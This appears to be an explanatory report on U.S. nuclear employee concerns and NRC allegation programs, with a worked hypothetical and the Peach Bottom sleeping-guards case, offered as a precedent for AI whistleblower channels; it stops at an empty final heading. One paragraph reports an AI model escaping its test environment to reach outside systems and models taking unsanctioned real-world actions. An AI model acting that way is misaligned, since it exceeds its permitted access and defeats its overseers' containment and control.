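# Nuclear Allegation and Employee Concerns Programs as Precedents for AI

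## What are nuclear allegation and employee concerns programs, and why compare them with AI?

Nuclear workers in the United States can report a safety problem to someone other than their own supervisor. Many nuclear employers run an employee concerns program (ECP), an office outside the normal chain of command that receives and investigates workers' concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial reactors, runs an allegation program, which lets workers report problems outside the company. Workers at the government's own nuclear sites deal mainly with the Department of Energy (DOE) instead.

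Since 2024, employees of frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have been asking for a safe way to raise safety concerns. The nuclear programs have dealt with that problem for several decades, with some discouraging results.

### One worker and a doubtful test

Suppose a backup cooling pump at a commercial reactor officially passes a safety test, but a maintenance technician who was in the room thinks the crew took the reading before the flow had settled.

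She would ordinarily tell her supervisor or enter the problem in the plant's corrective action program, where the company logs faults, ranks them by safety significance and fixes them. The NRC's *What is an Allegation* describes this program as the primary mechanism for finding and resolving problems. Most concerns go no further. In NUREG-1499, a reassessment of its own program, the NRC (1994) estimated that nuclear employees raise hundreds of concerns a day. The review team thought this direct route was the best one because the person who can fix the pump hears about it at once.

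It can fail for ordinary reasons. The technician may explain the problem badly, the supervisor may be busy, or they may already dislike each other. The review team observed that if she then goes over his head, he may feel that she is questioning his judgment, and she may see any later friction as retaliation, even if he never learned what she did.

An employee concerns program (ECP) lets a worker raise a concern within the company without going through her supervisor. An ombudsman, the quality assurance group or a senior manager with an open-door policy might do the same. The NRC encourages such alternatives but doesn't require them, and the ECPs that the review team examined in 1993 ranged from minimal to extensive.

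She can also go to the NRC. Its *Backgrounder on Allegations* lists several ways to do so, including a hotline, email, post, or talking to any staff member, who must pass the concern to an allegation coordinator. A review board then decides whether the agency will inspect, investigate, ask the company to look into it, or do nothing. However, if the pump problem is already in the corrective action program, the NRC does not count it as an allegation unless she can explain why the plant is handling it badly.

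The Department of Labor gets involved only if her employer punishes her. She then has 180 days to file a complaint with the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which can lead to reinstatement or back pay. The NRC can penalize the plant for the same act, but it cannot give her job back. A fired technician may therefore have to explain her firing to both agencies, and neither will focus mainly on the pump.

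### Licences, and the sites without them

A company that wants to run a reactor or handle nuclear material commercially needs a licence, and the NRC calls a company that holds one a licensee. As a condition of the licence, the licensee must follow the NRC's rules, admit its inspectors and, at a power reactor, maintain a formal quality assurance program. If it fails to do so, the NRC can fine it or stop it operating. Workers' reports have led to such action. NUREG-1499 cites the Peach Bottom power station, which the NRC ordered to shut down after concerns that its operators were inattentive, and a New Jersey irradiation company where an employee disclosed that someone had bypassed the safety interlocks.

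The licensee is primarily responsible for safety, partly on principle and partly because the NRC has too many licensees to check closely. In the early 1990s it oversaw more than 100 power plants and over 6,000 holders of materials licences, and by its own account could individually review only a small percentage of what they did. It needed the plants to find their own faults and someone to tell it when they were not doing so.

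The allegation program has about the same scope as the licensing system. According to the NRC's *Allegations* page, it covers licensees, licence applicants, their contractors and vendors, and the employees of any of these.

Much American nuclear work falls outside the NRC's oversight, for historical reasons. Until the mid-1970s a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, built up the weapons complex, promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress broke up the commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new NRC took over the regulation of civilian plants, while weapons and research went to an agency that became part of DOE in 1977. DOE owns sites such as Hanford in Washington State and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and hires contractors to run most of them. These sites mostly need no NRC licence. DOE writes the safety requirements, puts them into the contracts and largely checks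 compliance itself, so it is both the contractors' customer and their overseer. A contractor's employee at Hanford therefore has different places to take a concern than the technician at the commercial plant.

### What the words mean

The NRC uses "allegation" to mean any unverified assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy associated with NRC-regulated activities." The person who makes one, called the alleger, does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

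A concern is a single perceived problem, and one allegation may contain several. If the technician writes that the pump test was unsound, that a foreman altered the record to hide it, and that her crew is afraid to talk about it, her one allegation contains three concerns, which the NRC will treat differently. The first is technical. The second is about wrongdoing, meaning a violation that is deliberate or results from careless disregard. The third is about the safety-conscious work environment, the NRC's term for a workplace where people feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation.

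If the plant cut her pay for writing the letter, that would be discrimination. Here the word means only retaliation by an employer against someone for raising a safety concern. It covers firing and lesser changes to pay or working conditions. Lawyers call what she did "protected activity".

The NRC accepts complaints about a plant's safety-conscious work environment as allegations, because frightened workers will keep quiet about important faults. No regulation requires a plant to have such an environment, though, so the agency cannot issue a notice of violation even when it finds a complaint to be true. It can act on a proven case of retaliation, but it has to rely on milder forms of pressure to address a general atmosphere of fear.

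### 1978, 1994 and 1996

In 1977 the NRC said its general powers already allowed it to investigate retaliation and punish licensees for it, but its staff did not think those powers allowed it to help the worker. Congress filled that gap in 1978 by adding an employee protection section to the Energy Reorganization Act and making the Department of Labor responsible for providing a remedy. The provision came from the Senate, and the House bill had no equivalent, according to the conference report (U.S. House of Representatives, 1978). The current text, on OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* page, bars employers from firing or otherwise discriminating against an employee for reporting an alleged violation to the employer, refusing to take part in an unlawful practice, or testifying before Congress.

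Retaliation continued anyway. When Congress strengthened the section in 1992, a U.S. House of Representatives report (1992) cited recent accounts of harassment at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, an NRC licensee, and at DOE's Hanford, Oak Ridge and Rocky Flats sites. The next year, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency was not adequately protecting people who brought it concerns, and NRC management appointed the team that wrote NUREG-1499.

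The team found that between 1990 and 1992 the NRC had received 433 allegations of discrimination relating to power reactors, involving 58 of the 76 sites. Workers had also taken 196 complaints to the Department of Labor, of which 76 ended in a settlement or a finding of discrimination. These counts don't measure how much retaliation there was, because a plant may have few complaints either because its workers are satisfied or because they are afraid to complain. The team admitted that the NRC had no reliable tool for telling which. According to a later NRC summary (1999), people who had used the allegation program told the team that they feared the agency would reveal their identity, heard little about progress, and objected to the agency's practice of referring concerns back to the licensee.

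The NRC's own review team concluded that the existing processes did not give workers sufficient protection and were not structured to. Workers were protected only in the sense that retaliation was illegal. They could not count on either agency to defend them, or on the Department of Labor to back them in litigation after its investigators had found in their favour. The team worried that explaining these limits accurately to workers might discourage them from coming forward. It made 47 recommendations, and by about 1999 the NRC reported that its staff had finished with 45 of them.

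The review led to a policy statement, the NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), which sets out how the licensee and the NRC divide the work of handling concerns like the technician's. The NRC expects, but does not require, her to tell the licensee first, or at the same time as she tells the NRC, because the licensee knows the equipment and can act soonest. The agency describes itself as a "safety valve" and not a substitute forum. It also warned employers that it would look closely at any case in which they punished someone for going directly to the agency.

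The wording was a compromise. Some commenters on the draft feared that telling workers to go to their employer first would keep frightened workers away from the NRC, and the agency deleted one sentence in response. Others found the passages on ECPs too prescriptive, so the final version makes clear that licensees don't have to have one. The statement created no new requirements, and any force it has comes from existing rules against retaliation.

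The agency behind these rules is changing. Under an April 2026 NRC reorganization plan, the Office of Investigations, which handles wrongdoing and retaliation, becomes a division under the chief reactor inspector. A September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put the number of regulations under revision at 47 and treated the reorganization as complete. ProPublica counted 443 departures from the NRC and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026. Meanwhile, the agency expects a large increase in applications for advanced reactors, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from GAO, the congressional audit office.

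### Why AI invites the comparison

Most people who can see a dangerous fault in a frontier model before release work for the company that built it. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had spotted the risk beforehand and told a government body. Fortune (2026) reported that models under internal test at both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, and that more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs had signed a letter in July as concern grew.

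The evidence is also technical. Someone judging a claim that a company ran a dangerous-capability test badly needs to know how such tests work, just as someone judging the technician's complaint needs to know about pumps. The staff of a general-purpose tip line would struggle to assess either.

Some of this information would be dangerous to publish. According to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in Congress since May 2025, would cover reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity or anyone else steal AI technology. An employee who posted the details of such a lapse online would help anyone trying to exploit it. Nuclear workers who notice a gap in a plant's defences face the same problem, and the obvious solution is a confidential channel to people who can act on the information.

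The analogy is imperfect because a pump has a required flow rate, while nobody has written down an equivalent for a great many AI risks. Sayidali and colleagues stress that many of the most serious risks are not yet illegal, so a law that protects only reports of violations does not cover reports about them. The nuclear model still helps here, since the NRC's definition of an allegation includes inadequacies that violate no requirement.

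Few people have made this comparison, and those who have mostly discuss only the 1978 statute. The National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) lists it with later laws for federal employees, airlines and Wall Street as evidence that Congress protects whistleblowers sector by sector. Smulison, writing for the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the AI bill, argues that AI workers lack the clear statutory protection that nuclear and aviation workers have. Neither article discusses how the NRC receives a report and finds out whether it is true. This is a little surprising because the center's chairman, Stephen Kohn, co-wrote *Response to NRC Review Team Proposal for Protecting Whistleblowers from Retaliation* (Colapinto and Kohn, 1994), a reply to NUREG-1499 that appeared within weeks of it.

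More detailed proposals for AI tend to draw on financial whistleblower programs. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30 percent that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission award. Sayidali and colleagues borrow from the same body of law. The model is attractive because the SEC's program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. But such a reward depends on a violation that ends in a fine. The technician wants somebody to test the pump again, and an AI employee worried about a botched evaluation probably wants something similar. Beri and Baker also say that they cover only how to attract tips, not how an office should process them, and processing is most of what the NRC's allegation program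 does.

The nuclear system handles employees' concerns at plants that need a licence to operate. No frontier AI developer holds anything like a reactor licence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, argues that ordinary whistleblower protections would cover reports of illegal activity once a regulatory regime had specified what was illegal. Some of the technician's routes for raising a concern would survive without a licence. She could still go to her supervisor, and a company can choose to run an internal channel, as OpenAI has done with an anonymous Integrity Line since April 2024. Congress can also forbid retaliation without licensing anybody. The route through the NRC might not survive. When the NRC asks a plant about a pump, its operator is answering an agency that can send an inspector and shut the reactor down. An AI office with a hotline and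 an email address would start with neither power. This raises the question of how much of the nuclear system works without a licence.

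## How does the NRC screen a report?

NRC staff handle every allegation under a written procedure, Management Directive 8.8. The current version is the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (January 2024). It binds the agency's own employees, so most of it specifies who must do what, and by when.

Suppose that on 1 March, a technician at a commercial reactor talks to the NRC's resident inspector, who works at the plant. The technician says that his crew signed off on a backup generator test that it never ran, that a manager knew, and that the plant then moved him off his shift. The generator powers the cooling pumps if the plant loses outside electricity.

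### The first five days

A person reporting a concern does not have to find the right office, because the NRC trains all its employees to recognize an allegation, normally within 30 days of starting work. Staff can also identify allegations in news reports or social media posts, so someone who complains about a plant on Facebook may become an alleger without contacting the NRC.

The NRC accepts any concern that fits its definition of an allegation, and the technician needs no documents. The program therefore receives a fair amount of material that has nothing to do with reactors. In *Meeting of Organization of Agreement States (OAS)*, Hawkins (2025), a member of the NRC's allegation staff, explained to state regulators how the staff deal with people selling slightly radioactive pendants, water filters and "anti-EMF" stickers online. Even so, the agency received only 261 allegations in 2024,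 according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. At about five a week for the whole country, a senior manager can look at every one.

If the technician tries to speak off the record, the inspector has to explain that the NRC accepts all information officially and acts on it. The inspector should also ask for the technician's name and contact details, so that the agency can ask him further questions and tell him what it found. The inspector should explain how far the agency can protect the technician's identity. The NRC accepts anonymous reports too, but it can't reply to the people who submit them.

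The inspector then tells a supervisor, writes the allegation down and should get it to the office's allegation coordinator within five calendar days, in this case by 6 March. The inspector should not keep a copy once the coordinator has it. The coordinator numbers the allegation, opens a file and enters each concern separately in a restricted database, without the technician's name.

The inspector, the supervisor and the coordinator decide early on whether the danger is too urgent for the normal process. If they think it isn't, staff generally don't try to establish whether the allegation is true, or discuss it with the plant, until a review board has met. They wait even though the generator might not work, because a casual question from the inspector could tell the manager that somebody has talked, and leave time to alter the records.

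### One report, three concerns

A typical allegation contains one to three concerns. According to the trends report, the amount of work depends more on the number of concerns than on the number of allegations. The technician's report contains three concerns, which staff separate because each needs different evidence, gathered mostly by different people.

The technical concern is that the plant has not tested its generator. An inspector could compare the test record with the operating logs or watch the plant run the test. The inspector would not need to know whether the crew was careless or dishonest, because the generator would be untested either way.

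Motives do matter to the wrongdoing concern, which covers the false signature and the manager who knew about it. If the crew honestly believed that the previous shift had run the test, the record is still wrong, but the signature may not be misconduct. The NRC tells its staff to look for signs of deliberate violation even if the alleger has not suggested one. For the board's first meeting or shortly afterwards, the staff should also draft a notice of violation identifying the regulation that someone may have broken on purpose. This is useful because the staff must find an actual rule before investigators start interviewing people. According to NRC inspection guidance, only the agency's general counsel can decide whether a violation was willful, which is a legal decision based on facts from an investigation.

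The shift change is the discrimination concern, and here the NRC does apply a test before going further. The technician must describe facts that reasonably suggest retaliation, which lawyers call a prima facie showing. It has four parts:

- He engaged in protected activity, for example by telling his employer about an alleged violation.
- The employer took an adverse action against him. A transfer to a less desirable position can count.
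- The people responsible for the action knew about his protected activity.
- The protected activity was at least part of the reason for the action.

He first says that the plant moved him "then", but not whether he had already spoken up. If he had objected to the missing test and the manager changed his shift a week later, his discrimination concern probably passes. If he told nobody until he spoke to the inspector on 1 March, the plant cannot have moved him for speaking up, and the concern fails. That would not affect the generator concern.

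In 2024 only 41 percent of the discrimination concerns from reactor sites met this test, up from 39 percent in 2023. The rest were not necessarily false, since some workers may have left out a fact they didn't know was important. But the low rate does mean that the program is much more open to information about equipment than to complaints about how workers were treated. A worker who comes to the NRC mainly because of what his employer did to him may find this hard to understand.

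### The Allegation Review Board

The coordinator next calls a meeting of an Allegation Review Board (ARB), normally within 30 calendar days of the NRC receiving the report. For the technician's report, that means by 31 March. The board belongs to the NRC office responsible for the matter. The regional office usually handles a fault at one reactor, and headquarters handles problems that could affect many plants.

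A board needs at least three people: a chair, the coordinator, and at least one other responsible person from the coordinator's office. The chair is an office director, a division director or deputy, or another senior manager acting for one of them. Because the technician has alleged wrongdoing and discrimination, someone from the Office of Investigations and an agency lawyer should also attend. If either cannot, the board asks that person to review its decisions afterwards and say whether it needs to discuss them again.

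The directive does not provide for the technician or the plant to attend this meeting. The technician can ask for an interview if he thinks he could explain the problem better in person, and staff should make every effort to arrange one. The NRC can pay his travel costs if a manager approves.

At this stage the board judges how much each concern would matter to safety if it were true, without deciding whether it is. The board then chooses how the agency will look into the concern and assigns the work to someone, with an estimated completion date. It can order an inspection or a technical review, write to the plant for information, ask for an investigation, get an answer from another NRC office or an outside agency, or combine several of these.

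For the generator, the board might send an inspector to the plant. It might also ask investigators to look into the signature, giving the case a high, normal or low priority. An inspection and an investigation can interfere with each other, so technical staff should normally consult the investigators before inspecting anything or telling the plant anything. For the shift change, if the technician passes the four-part test, the board will offer him mediation before it asks for an investigation.

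Sometimes a report is too vague for any of this. If the technician had said only that people at the plant sign for work they haven't done, the board would first send staff back to him for details. It can also borrow an investigator to help with the interviews without opening a full investigation.

The chair makes the final decision on what the agency does, and the coordinator records the decisions and the reasons for them. This helps because the chair is senior enough to ensure that someone inspects the generator, but the chair or a close colleague probably also has to find time for the inspection in an already full schedule. If NRC offices disagree about whether to investigate wrongdoing, or how urgently, they can take the dispute to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official, but the technician has no part in that process.

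The board must meet again if new information changes the importance of a concern or suggests a different approach. The technician is a likely source of such information. If investigators interview him, the technical staff should read the transcript and might learn that the crew had skipped a test on a second generator too.

Otherwise the board should return to the case six months after receipt, on 1 September, and about every four months after that. It does not have to do so if the only matters still open are with the investigators or the Department of Labor. In that case, managers can deal with an investigation in their regular meetings with the investigators. So once the generator question is settled, the false signature and the shift change could stay open for a long time without coming back to the board.

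Nearly all these deadlines are worded with "normally" or "should", and the directive sets no date by which the NRC must finish. Offices are to evaluate allegations as promptly as their resources allow.

### When the generator cannot wait

The process changes if the report raises an overriding safety issue. The NRC uses this term for an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both, and that calls for timely action by the licensee. The definition is fairly broad because it includes potential threats.

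Suppose the technician adds that the plant's other backup generator is disassembled for repair while the reactor is running. If the untested generator also fails, the plant may have no backup power. The coordinator should brief NRC managers, who can act immediately and call the plant without waiting for a board to meet. The board then meets as soon as practicable to confirm what the managers did and plan the rest of the response. If the managers who made the decision included the people a board requires, and they approved a plan for evaluating the report, the NRC can count their discussion as the board's first meeting.

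Some of the usual precautions give way as well. The agency would not normally ask a plant about an allegation if the question might expose the person who made it, or help someone under investigation. With an overriding safety issue, staff normally put the question by telephone anyway and confirm it in writing. They try to tell the technician, but they don't wait to hear whether he objects. (A person with a formal confidentiality agreement normally gets a chance to object first, though staff can sometimes go ahead regardless.)

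The investigators may well dislike this, because the call could warn the manager. They advise on how much the call would harm their case, and the office responsible for the technical problem then decides whether the danger justifies the risk to the case. In the example, the NRC might weaken its case against the manager to get the generator tested that afternoon. This seems the right priority for a safety agency.

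Screening relies heavily on the first few people who hear the report. The technician may not think to mention the second generator, and a headquarters clerk who takes his call might not know to ask about it. If nobody spots the urgency, the board might not discuss the report for another month.

### What the technician hears back

The allegers who spoke to the NRC's 1994 review team complained that they heard little about the progress of their allegations. Under the current directive, the technician should get at least two letters if the agency knows who he is.

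The NRC should normally send an acknowledgment letter within 30 days of receiving his report. The letter restates his concerns as the NRC understands them, so that he can spot anything the staff misunderstood or left out. It also covers practical matters, including whom to contact, the limits on protecting his identity, the Department of Labor process and whether the NRC may ask the plant about his report. If the board finds that he passed the discrimination test, the letter includes the offer of mediation.

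After that he may hear nothing for months, while still working for the manager he reported. If the case takes long, the NRC should normally write to him at least every 180 days about the concerns that remain open. For concerns about wrongdoing, the NRC need only tell him that the review is in progress.

The office cannot close the allegation until it has closed all three concerns and sent him a closure letter. This letter should set out the facts, how the NRC evaluated each concern and what it concluded. He might learn, for instance, that the plant had missed the test, but that investigators did not find that anyone had deliberately falsified the record. If the NRC relied on the plant's answer, the letter should describe that answer and how the staff checked it.

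Some reports are true but still don't count as substantiated. For example, the crew may have skipped the test on the day they signed for it, but the plant ran it later that week, within the time allowed, and had already corrected the record. The letter should then acknowledge that the technician had his facts right and explain why the NRC found no inadequacy. The agency can also close a concern because it has too little information to reach a conclusion, if the board and the coordinator agree.

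Some closure letters are less informative. The NRC limits what it writes about security problems. If it is planning enforcement action, it normally cannot tell the technician the results of an investigation until it has told the plant. If an alleger is anonymous, or gives a name but insists on no further contact, the coordinator puts a memorandum in the file instead of sending a letter. In the second case, staff should first explain why it would help to stay involved, and then respect the person's wishes.

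If the technician thinks the NRC got it wrong, he can write back, for example to point out that the inspector looked at the records for a different generator. Staff and the coordinator must compare his objection with the closure letter, and the board has to meet again so that senior managers can discuss it. He should normally get an answer within 30 days, or an interim reply if the agency needs longer. If his objection contains a new allegation, the NRC acknowledges that too.

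This is a real second review, but it isn't independent, because the board that reconsiders the case comes from the office that closed it. The directive provides no appeal to an outside reviewer. The technician could complain to the NRC's inspector general if he believed that staff had behaved improperly or mismanaged the program, but that complaint would be about the staff and might never settle whether the generator works.

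### Reports that go somewhere else

The NRC does not use the allegation process for problems that a plant is already handling in its corrective action program. It also excludes several other kinds of report, which another body or procedure usually handles.

| What the person reports | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Misconduct by NRC employees or contractors | The NRC's inspector general |
| A technical disagreement raised by an NRC employee | NRC management, or the agency's program for differing staff views |
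| An ordinary workplace hazard, such as an unguarded ladder | The licensee, and OSHA where appropriate |
| A problem at a company that a state regulates under an agreement with the NRC | The state regulator |
| Poor performance or wrongdoing by that state regulator | The NRC's office for nuclear materials |
| A matter already in a formal petition or hearing | The petition or hearing |

The state agreements cover certain radioactive materials, such as those in industrial gauges, but not power reactors. A worker who contacts the NRC about a company covered by one of these agreements may not know the agreement exists. If the worker refuses to deal with the state, the NRC will still pass on the concern and will withhold the worker's name, but a worker who wants an answer will have to ask the state.

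The NRC applies its strictest separation to complaints about itself. If the technician also says that the resident inspector knew about the missing test and did nothing, staff send that part to the inspector general, keep it out of the allegation database and should not discuss it at the board. They must also remove or redact the related records in the allegation file. Otherwise the inspector's colleagues would read the accusation and perhaps judge it. The board would still handle the concerns about the generator, the signature and the shift change. A separate NRC directive, *Reporting Suspected Wrongdoing and Processing OIG Referrals* (2022), covers this route. The inspector general's office also has procedures for sending any safety allegations it receives to the responsible NRC office.

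NRC engineers raise their own technical doubts through a different program, which the agency revised in 2026. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, an official named King admits that the NRC had been slow to resolve these disagreements and says many were not very important to safety.

The NRC does not treat claims made on someone else's behalf as discrimination allegations, so a colleague's report that the plant punished the technician would not qualify. But if the colleague said that the episode had made her crew afraid to raise problems, the NRC would count that as a concern about the work environment.

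Likewise, when a plant employee tells an inspector about a fault as part of the job, the NRC usually treats the conversation as routine business, but it counts reports of wrongdoing as allegations. In 2024, 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns in the program came from licensees reporting in their official capacity, often about their own staff or managers. A good part of the allegation total therefore comes from companies, which makes it a poor measure of how many workers are reporting on their employers.

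When a matter clearly falls outside the NRC's jurisdiction, the coordinator can send it to the right agency without involving a board. The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), the more detailed companion to the directive, has a section on how to respond when someone objects and asks the agency to treat a "non-allegation" as an allegation.

### Changes since January 2024

The NRC does not appear to have replaced the directive. Its index of such documents, *Volume 8*, lists the January 2024 version as active, but the agency last updated that page in February 2024, so the listing is weak evidence that the version is still current. The NRC can also change the process between revisions by issuing guidance memoranda, and the 2024 text incorporates three, from 2018, 2019 and 2020.

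The allegation process may change. In August 2025, Hawkins told the state regulators that the NRC was reviewing it to find efficiencies, and promised to tell them the outcome.

The 2026 reorganization has made parts of the directive out of date. Under the directive, the director of the Office of Enforcement appoints the adviser who oversees the allegation program, approves interim guidance, and must approve any decision not to offer mediation to a worker who has passed the discrimination test. Under the plan in the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, the enforcement office's allegation staff move to the materials office and to the new reactor inspection office, which also takes over supervision of the program. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the enforcement office will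 no longer be a separate office and that the security office, one of those the directive made responsible for evaluating allegations, will be dissolved.

The technician would probably notice little difference at first. He could still talk to the resident inspector, and a coordinator could still call a board. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists open cases by plant up to June 2026, so the program was still running in the middle of the reorganization.

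The change in supervision could matter more over time. Each board decides case by case how much effort a report deserves, so two regions could treat the same missed generator test differently. As a safeguard, the program's adviser assesses every region's handling of allegations every two years. Until 2026 that adviser worked for a separate enforcement office. Now the chief reactor inspector oversees both the program and the regional administrators who set up the boards. The NRC accepts that it may lose some of the efficiency of a central office, but expects strong oversight to keep the regions consistent.

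## Who finds out whether the report is true?

The Allegation Review Board chooses how to look into a concern. It can ask the company that the worker complained about to do the checking, which is controversial largely because of what happened in 2007 at the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania.

### Engineers, specialists and investigators

An NRC inspector can check at the plant whether the technician's crew signed for a generator test that it never ran. If the concern is about a document, such as a calculation of how much load the generator can carry, an engineer may be able to settle it at a desk. Either way, the inspector or engineer writes down what the review covered and whether the concern was valid, and a branch chief has to agree with the reasons for closing the concern.

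When regional staff lack the knowledge to judge a concern, they can send a technical assistance request to specialists in the reactor and materials offices at headquarters. Under the NRC's 2024 directive, the specialists' office must agree to take the question, and the region must make clear that the request comes from an allegation, so that the specialists know about the deadlines. The region remains responsible for the case. If the whole matter belongs at headquarters, for example because 20 plants use the same generator, the region can transfer it instead.

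The Office of Investigations (OI) would handle the false signature. Its agents can open a case on their own initiative or at the request of NRC staff or commissioners. If they substantiate wrongdoing, they inform the Department of Justice, which may prosecute. When Justice accepts a case, the NRC generally suspends its own investigation and enforcement until the prosecutors finish, so the technician has to wait for his answer.

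### Asking the company

A request for information (RFI) is a letter in which the NRC describes a concern to the licensee and asks for a written report on it. The directive tells staff to use RFIs "whenever possible and appropriate", and in every case involving an overriding safety issue.

The main reason is that the licensee is responsible for safety and, with the staff, equipment and records at hand, can act soonest. The NRC wants workers to tell the licensee first for the same reason. The NRC also hopes to learn how well the licensee handles employees' concerns, and thinks the licensee may learn something about its own safety culture.

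Outside emergencies, staff generally do not send an RFI if any of these conditions applies:

- The NRC could not give the company enough detail without exposing the alleger, unless the alleger accepts that risk.
- The company could use what it learned to compromise an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior managers, or the people who would normally receive the letter, so that an independent and effective evaluation is unlikely.
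- The information came from a federal or state agency that does not want the company to have it.

The technician's manager knew about the false signature, so a letter about it could warn him before the investigators arrived. A letter about the generator alone might be acceptable, depending on how many people knew about the missing test. The board should also consider the technician's view, the plant's record of answering earlier RFIs, and whether an inspection would work better. Staff should make all reasonable efforts to tell the technician before they send any letter.

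The letter leaves out his name, and the NRC does not publish the letter. In it, the NRC asks the company to explain who did the evaluation, what qualified them and how independent they were. If they interviewed people, the company should justify how many and supply the questions. The company should also call the NRC at the start to make sure both sides understand the job the same way.

NRC staff then review the answer and should verify some of it by other means. They can confirm that the procedures and calculations cited in the answer exist and are relevant, look at recent inspection results, ask the company further questions, or conduct an inspection. If the answer is poor, they can ask the company to try again or do the work themselves.

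The NRC added much of this detail after Peach Bottom.

### The sleeping guards

In 2007 Exelon owned the Peach Bottom nuclear plant and paid another company, Wackenhut, to guard it. That February a guard named Kerry Beal told his supervisor that colleagues were sleeping on duty. His supervisors told him to keep quiet and be a team player, according to *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that later took up the case.

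In March a former Wackenhut security manager, whom Washington Examiner's *Critics* identifies as John Jasinski, wrote to the NRC's resident inspectors on behalf of guards who were afraid to write themselves. He said guards worn out by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping for 10 to 15 minutes or longer in the plant's bullet-resistant watchtowers and elsewhere. He said they woke up for radio checks, sometimes because a colleague roused them. Earlier company surveys had failed, he said, because guards kept quiet. The Sun Journal quotes him as writing that guards felt "no one wants to really find out if anyone is sleeping."

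Jasinski advised the NRC to investigate covertly. He suggested putting hidden cameras in the towers and in the "staging area" (later usually called the ready room), where guards who were not at a post waited in case they were needed. He also suggested that NRC staff join the guard force undercover. He asked the agency not to contact him or tell Exelon or Wackenhut about his letter.

The regional review board met twice. An engineer had found three 2005 allegations about the guards in the plant's history, including one about sleeping in the towers. The NRC had substantiated none of them. The engineer also thought the letter contradicted itself, because guards could hardly have seen colleagues asleep in the towers if those colleagues were lying out of sight on the floor. Nobody asked Jasinski to explain, because the board respected his wish for no contact.

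OI decided not to investigate either. It required a "specific indication of wrongdoing beyond mere suspicion", according to NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008). Jasinski had given few details, and the board thought he was accusing Exelon of doing too little about the problem, rather than doing nothing. So the board sent Exelon all three of his concerns: that guards were sleeping, that they feared retaliation, and that Exelon's managers knew about the sleeping and had not dealt with it properly.

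The letter to Exelon went out on 30 April. By coincidence, four NRC security inspectors began a routine week-long inspection at Peach Bottom the same day. They toured three of the towers. Nobody had asked them to look for sleeping guards, and at least one of them did not know about the allegation.

Exelon gave the job to two investigators from its corporate staff who did not report to the plant's managers. They reviewed records of working hours and complaints, and interviewed five managers and nine guards. The NRC's letter had mentioned the towers and "other areas", but not the staging area or the fact that guards were waking each other for radio checks. The investigators therefore concentrated on the towers. They told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that they had never visited the ready room. On 30 May Exelon reported that it could not substantiate any of the three concerns.

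An NRC security inspector had some doubts about the answer. Exelon relied partly on supervisors' visits to the towers, for instance, but a guard would usually have time to wake up before the supervisor got in. The inspector phoned the plant to ask how the random radio checks worked and was satisfied with the reply. He later told the inspector general that the NRC lacked the resources to verify such answers routinely. His colleague, a branch chief, said he did not question a licensee's integrity unless he had a reason to. The NRC closed the file on 22 August.

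Nineteen days later a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told the NRC that he had a video of the guards. Beal had filmed it on four occasions between March and August. It showed ten guards from one team, on day and night shifts, asleep or otherwise inattentive in the ready room. The room was locked, so supervisors could not walk in unannounced, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside. Exelon's investigators had interviewed nobody from that team, because the team was off duty when they came.

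A special NRC inspection team confirmed what the video showed. It concluded that the guards had weakened parts of the plant's layered defences without significantly degrading its overall security. In a follow-up report, the NRC preliminarily rated the security significance as at least low to moderate. The video did not show whether anyone had slept in the towers, which was the part of Jasinski's letter the NRC had found hardest to believe.

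Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract and hired its own guards. It did not hire Beal, saying he "did not meet the selection criteria", according to the Washington Examiner's *Peach Bottom whistle-blower fired* (2007).

### Could the NRC have caught them?

Two inquiries in 2008 reached different conclusions about how badly the NRC had handled the case. The region's deputy administrator oversaw the agency's own review, although the two people who carried it out had not worked on the case. They concluded that staff had followed the procedure for two of the three concerns but should have looked more closely at Exelon's answer to the third, which was about what its managers knew.

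The inspector general was more critical. Under the rules at the time, staff were not supposed to refer allegations against a licensee's management, and the inspector general thought both the fear of retaliation and the managers' failure to act were such allegations. The region had also checked very little. It never asked how Exelon had chosen the people it interviewed, or how anyone could make "random observations" of guards in a tower, which the NRC's own reviewers believed was practically impossible.

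The review team doubted that a better effort would have changed the result, and some evidence supports this. Guards from the team in the video denied knowing about any sleeping even when the NRC's special inspection team interviewed them. After the reporter's call, resident inspectors began checking on the guards outside normal hours and caught nobody.

On the other hand, resident inspectors found inattentive guards at two other plants, Indian Point and Beaver Valley, during ordinary tours that year. Jasinski told the inspector general that he could have named guards who would confirm his story if the NRC had contacted him. Calling him was probably the agency's best chance of finding out whether his report was true, and would have taken little effort.

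### What changed, and what did not

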